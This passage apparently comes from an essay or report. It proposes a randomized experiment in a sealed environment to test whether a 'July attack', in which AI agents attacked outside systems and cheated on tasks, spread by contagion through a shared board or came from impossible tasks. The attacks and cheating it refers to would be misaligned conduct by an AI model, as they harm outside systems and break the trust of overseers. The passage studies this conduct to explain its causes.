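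An experiment could show how much of the July attack was contagion. A developer would give thousands of agents the same tasks, some solvable and some impossible, in a sealed environment, and let a random half of the agents with each kind of task read a shared board. If agents with impossible tasks attacked outside systems as often without the board as with it, the tasks would be the main cause. If agents with solvable tasks joined in only when they could read the board, the behavior would have spread by contagion to agents with little reason of their own to cheat.
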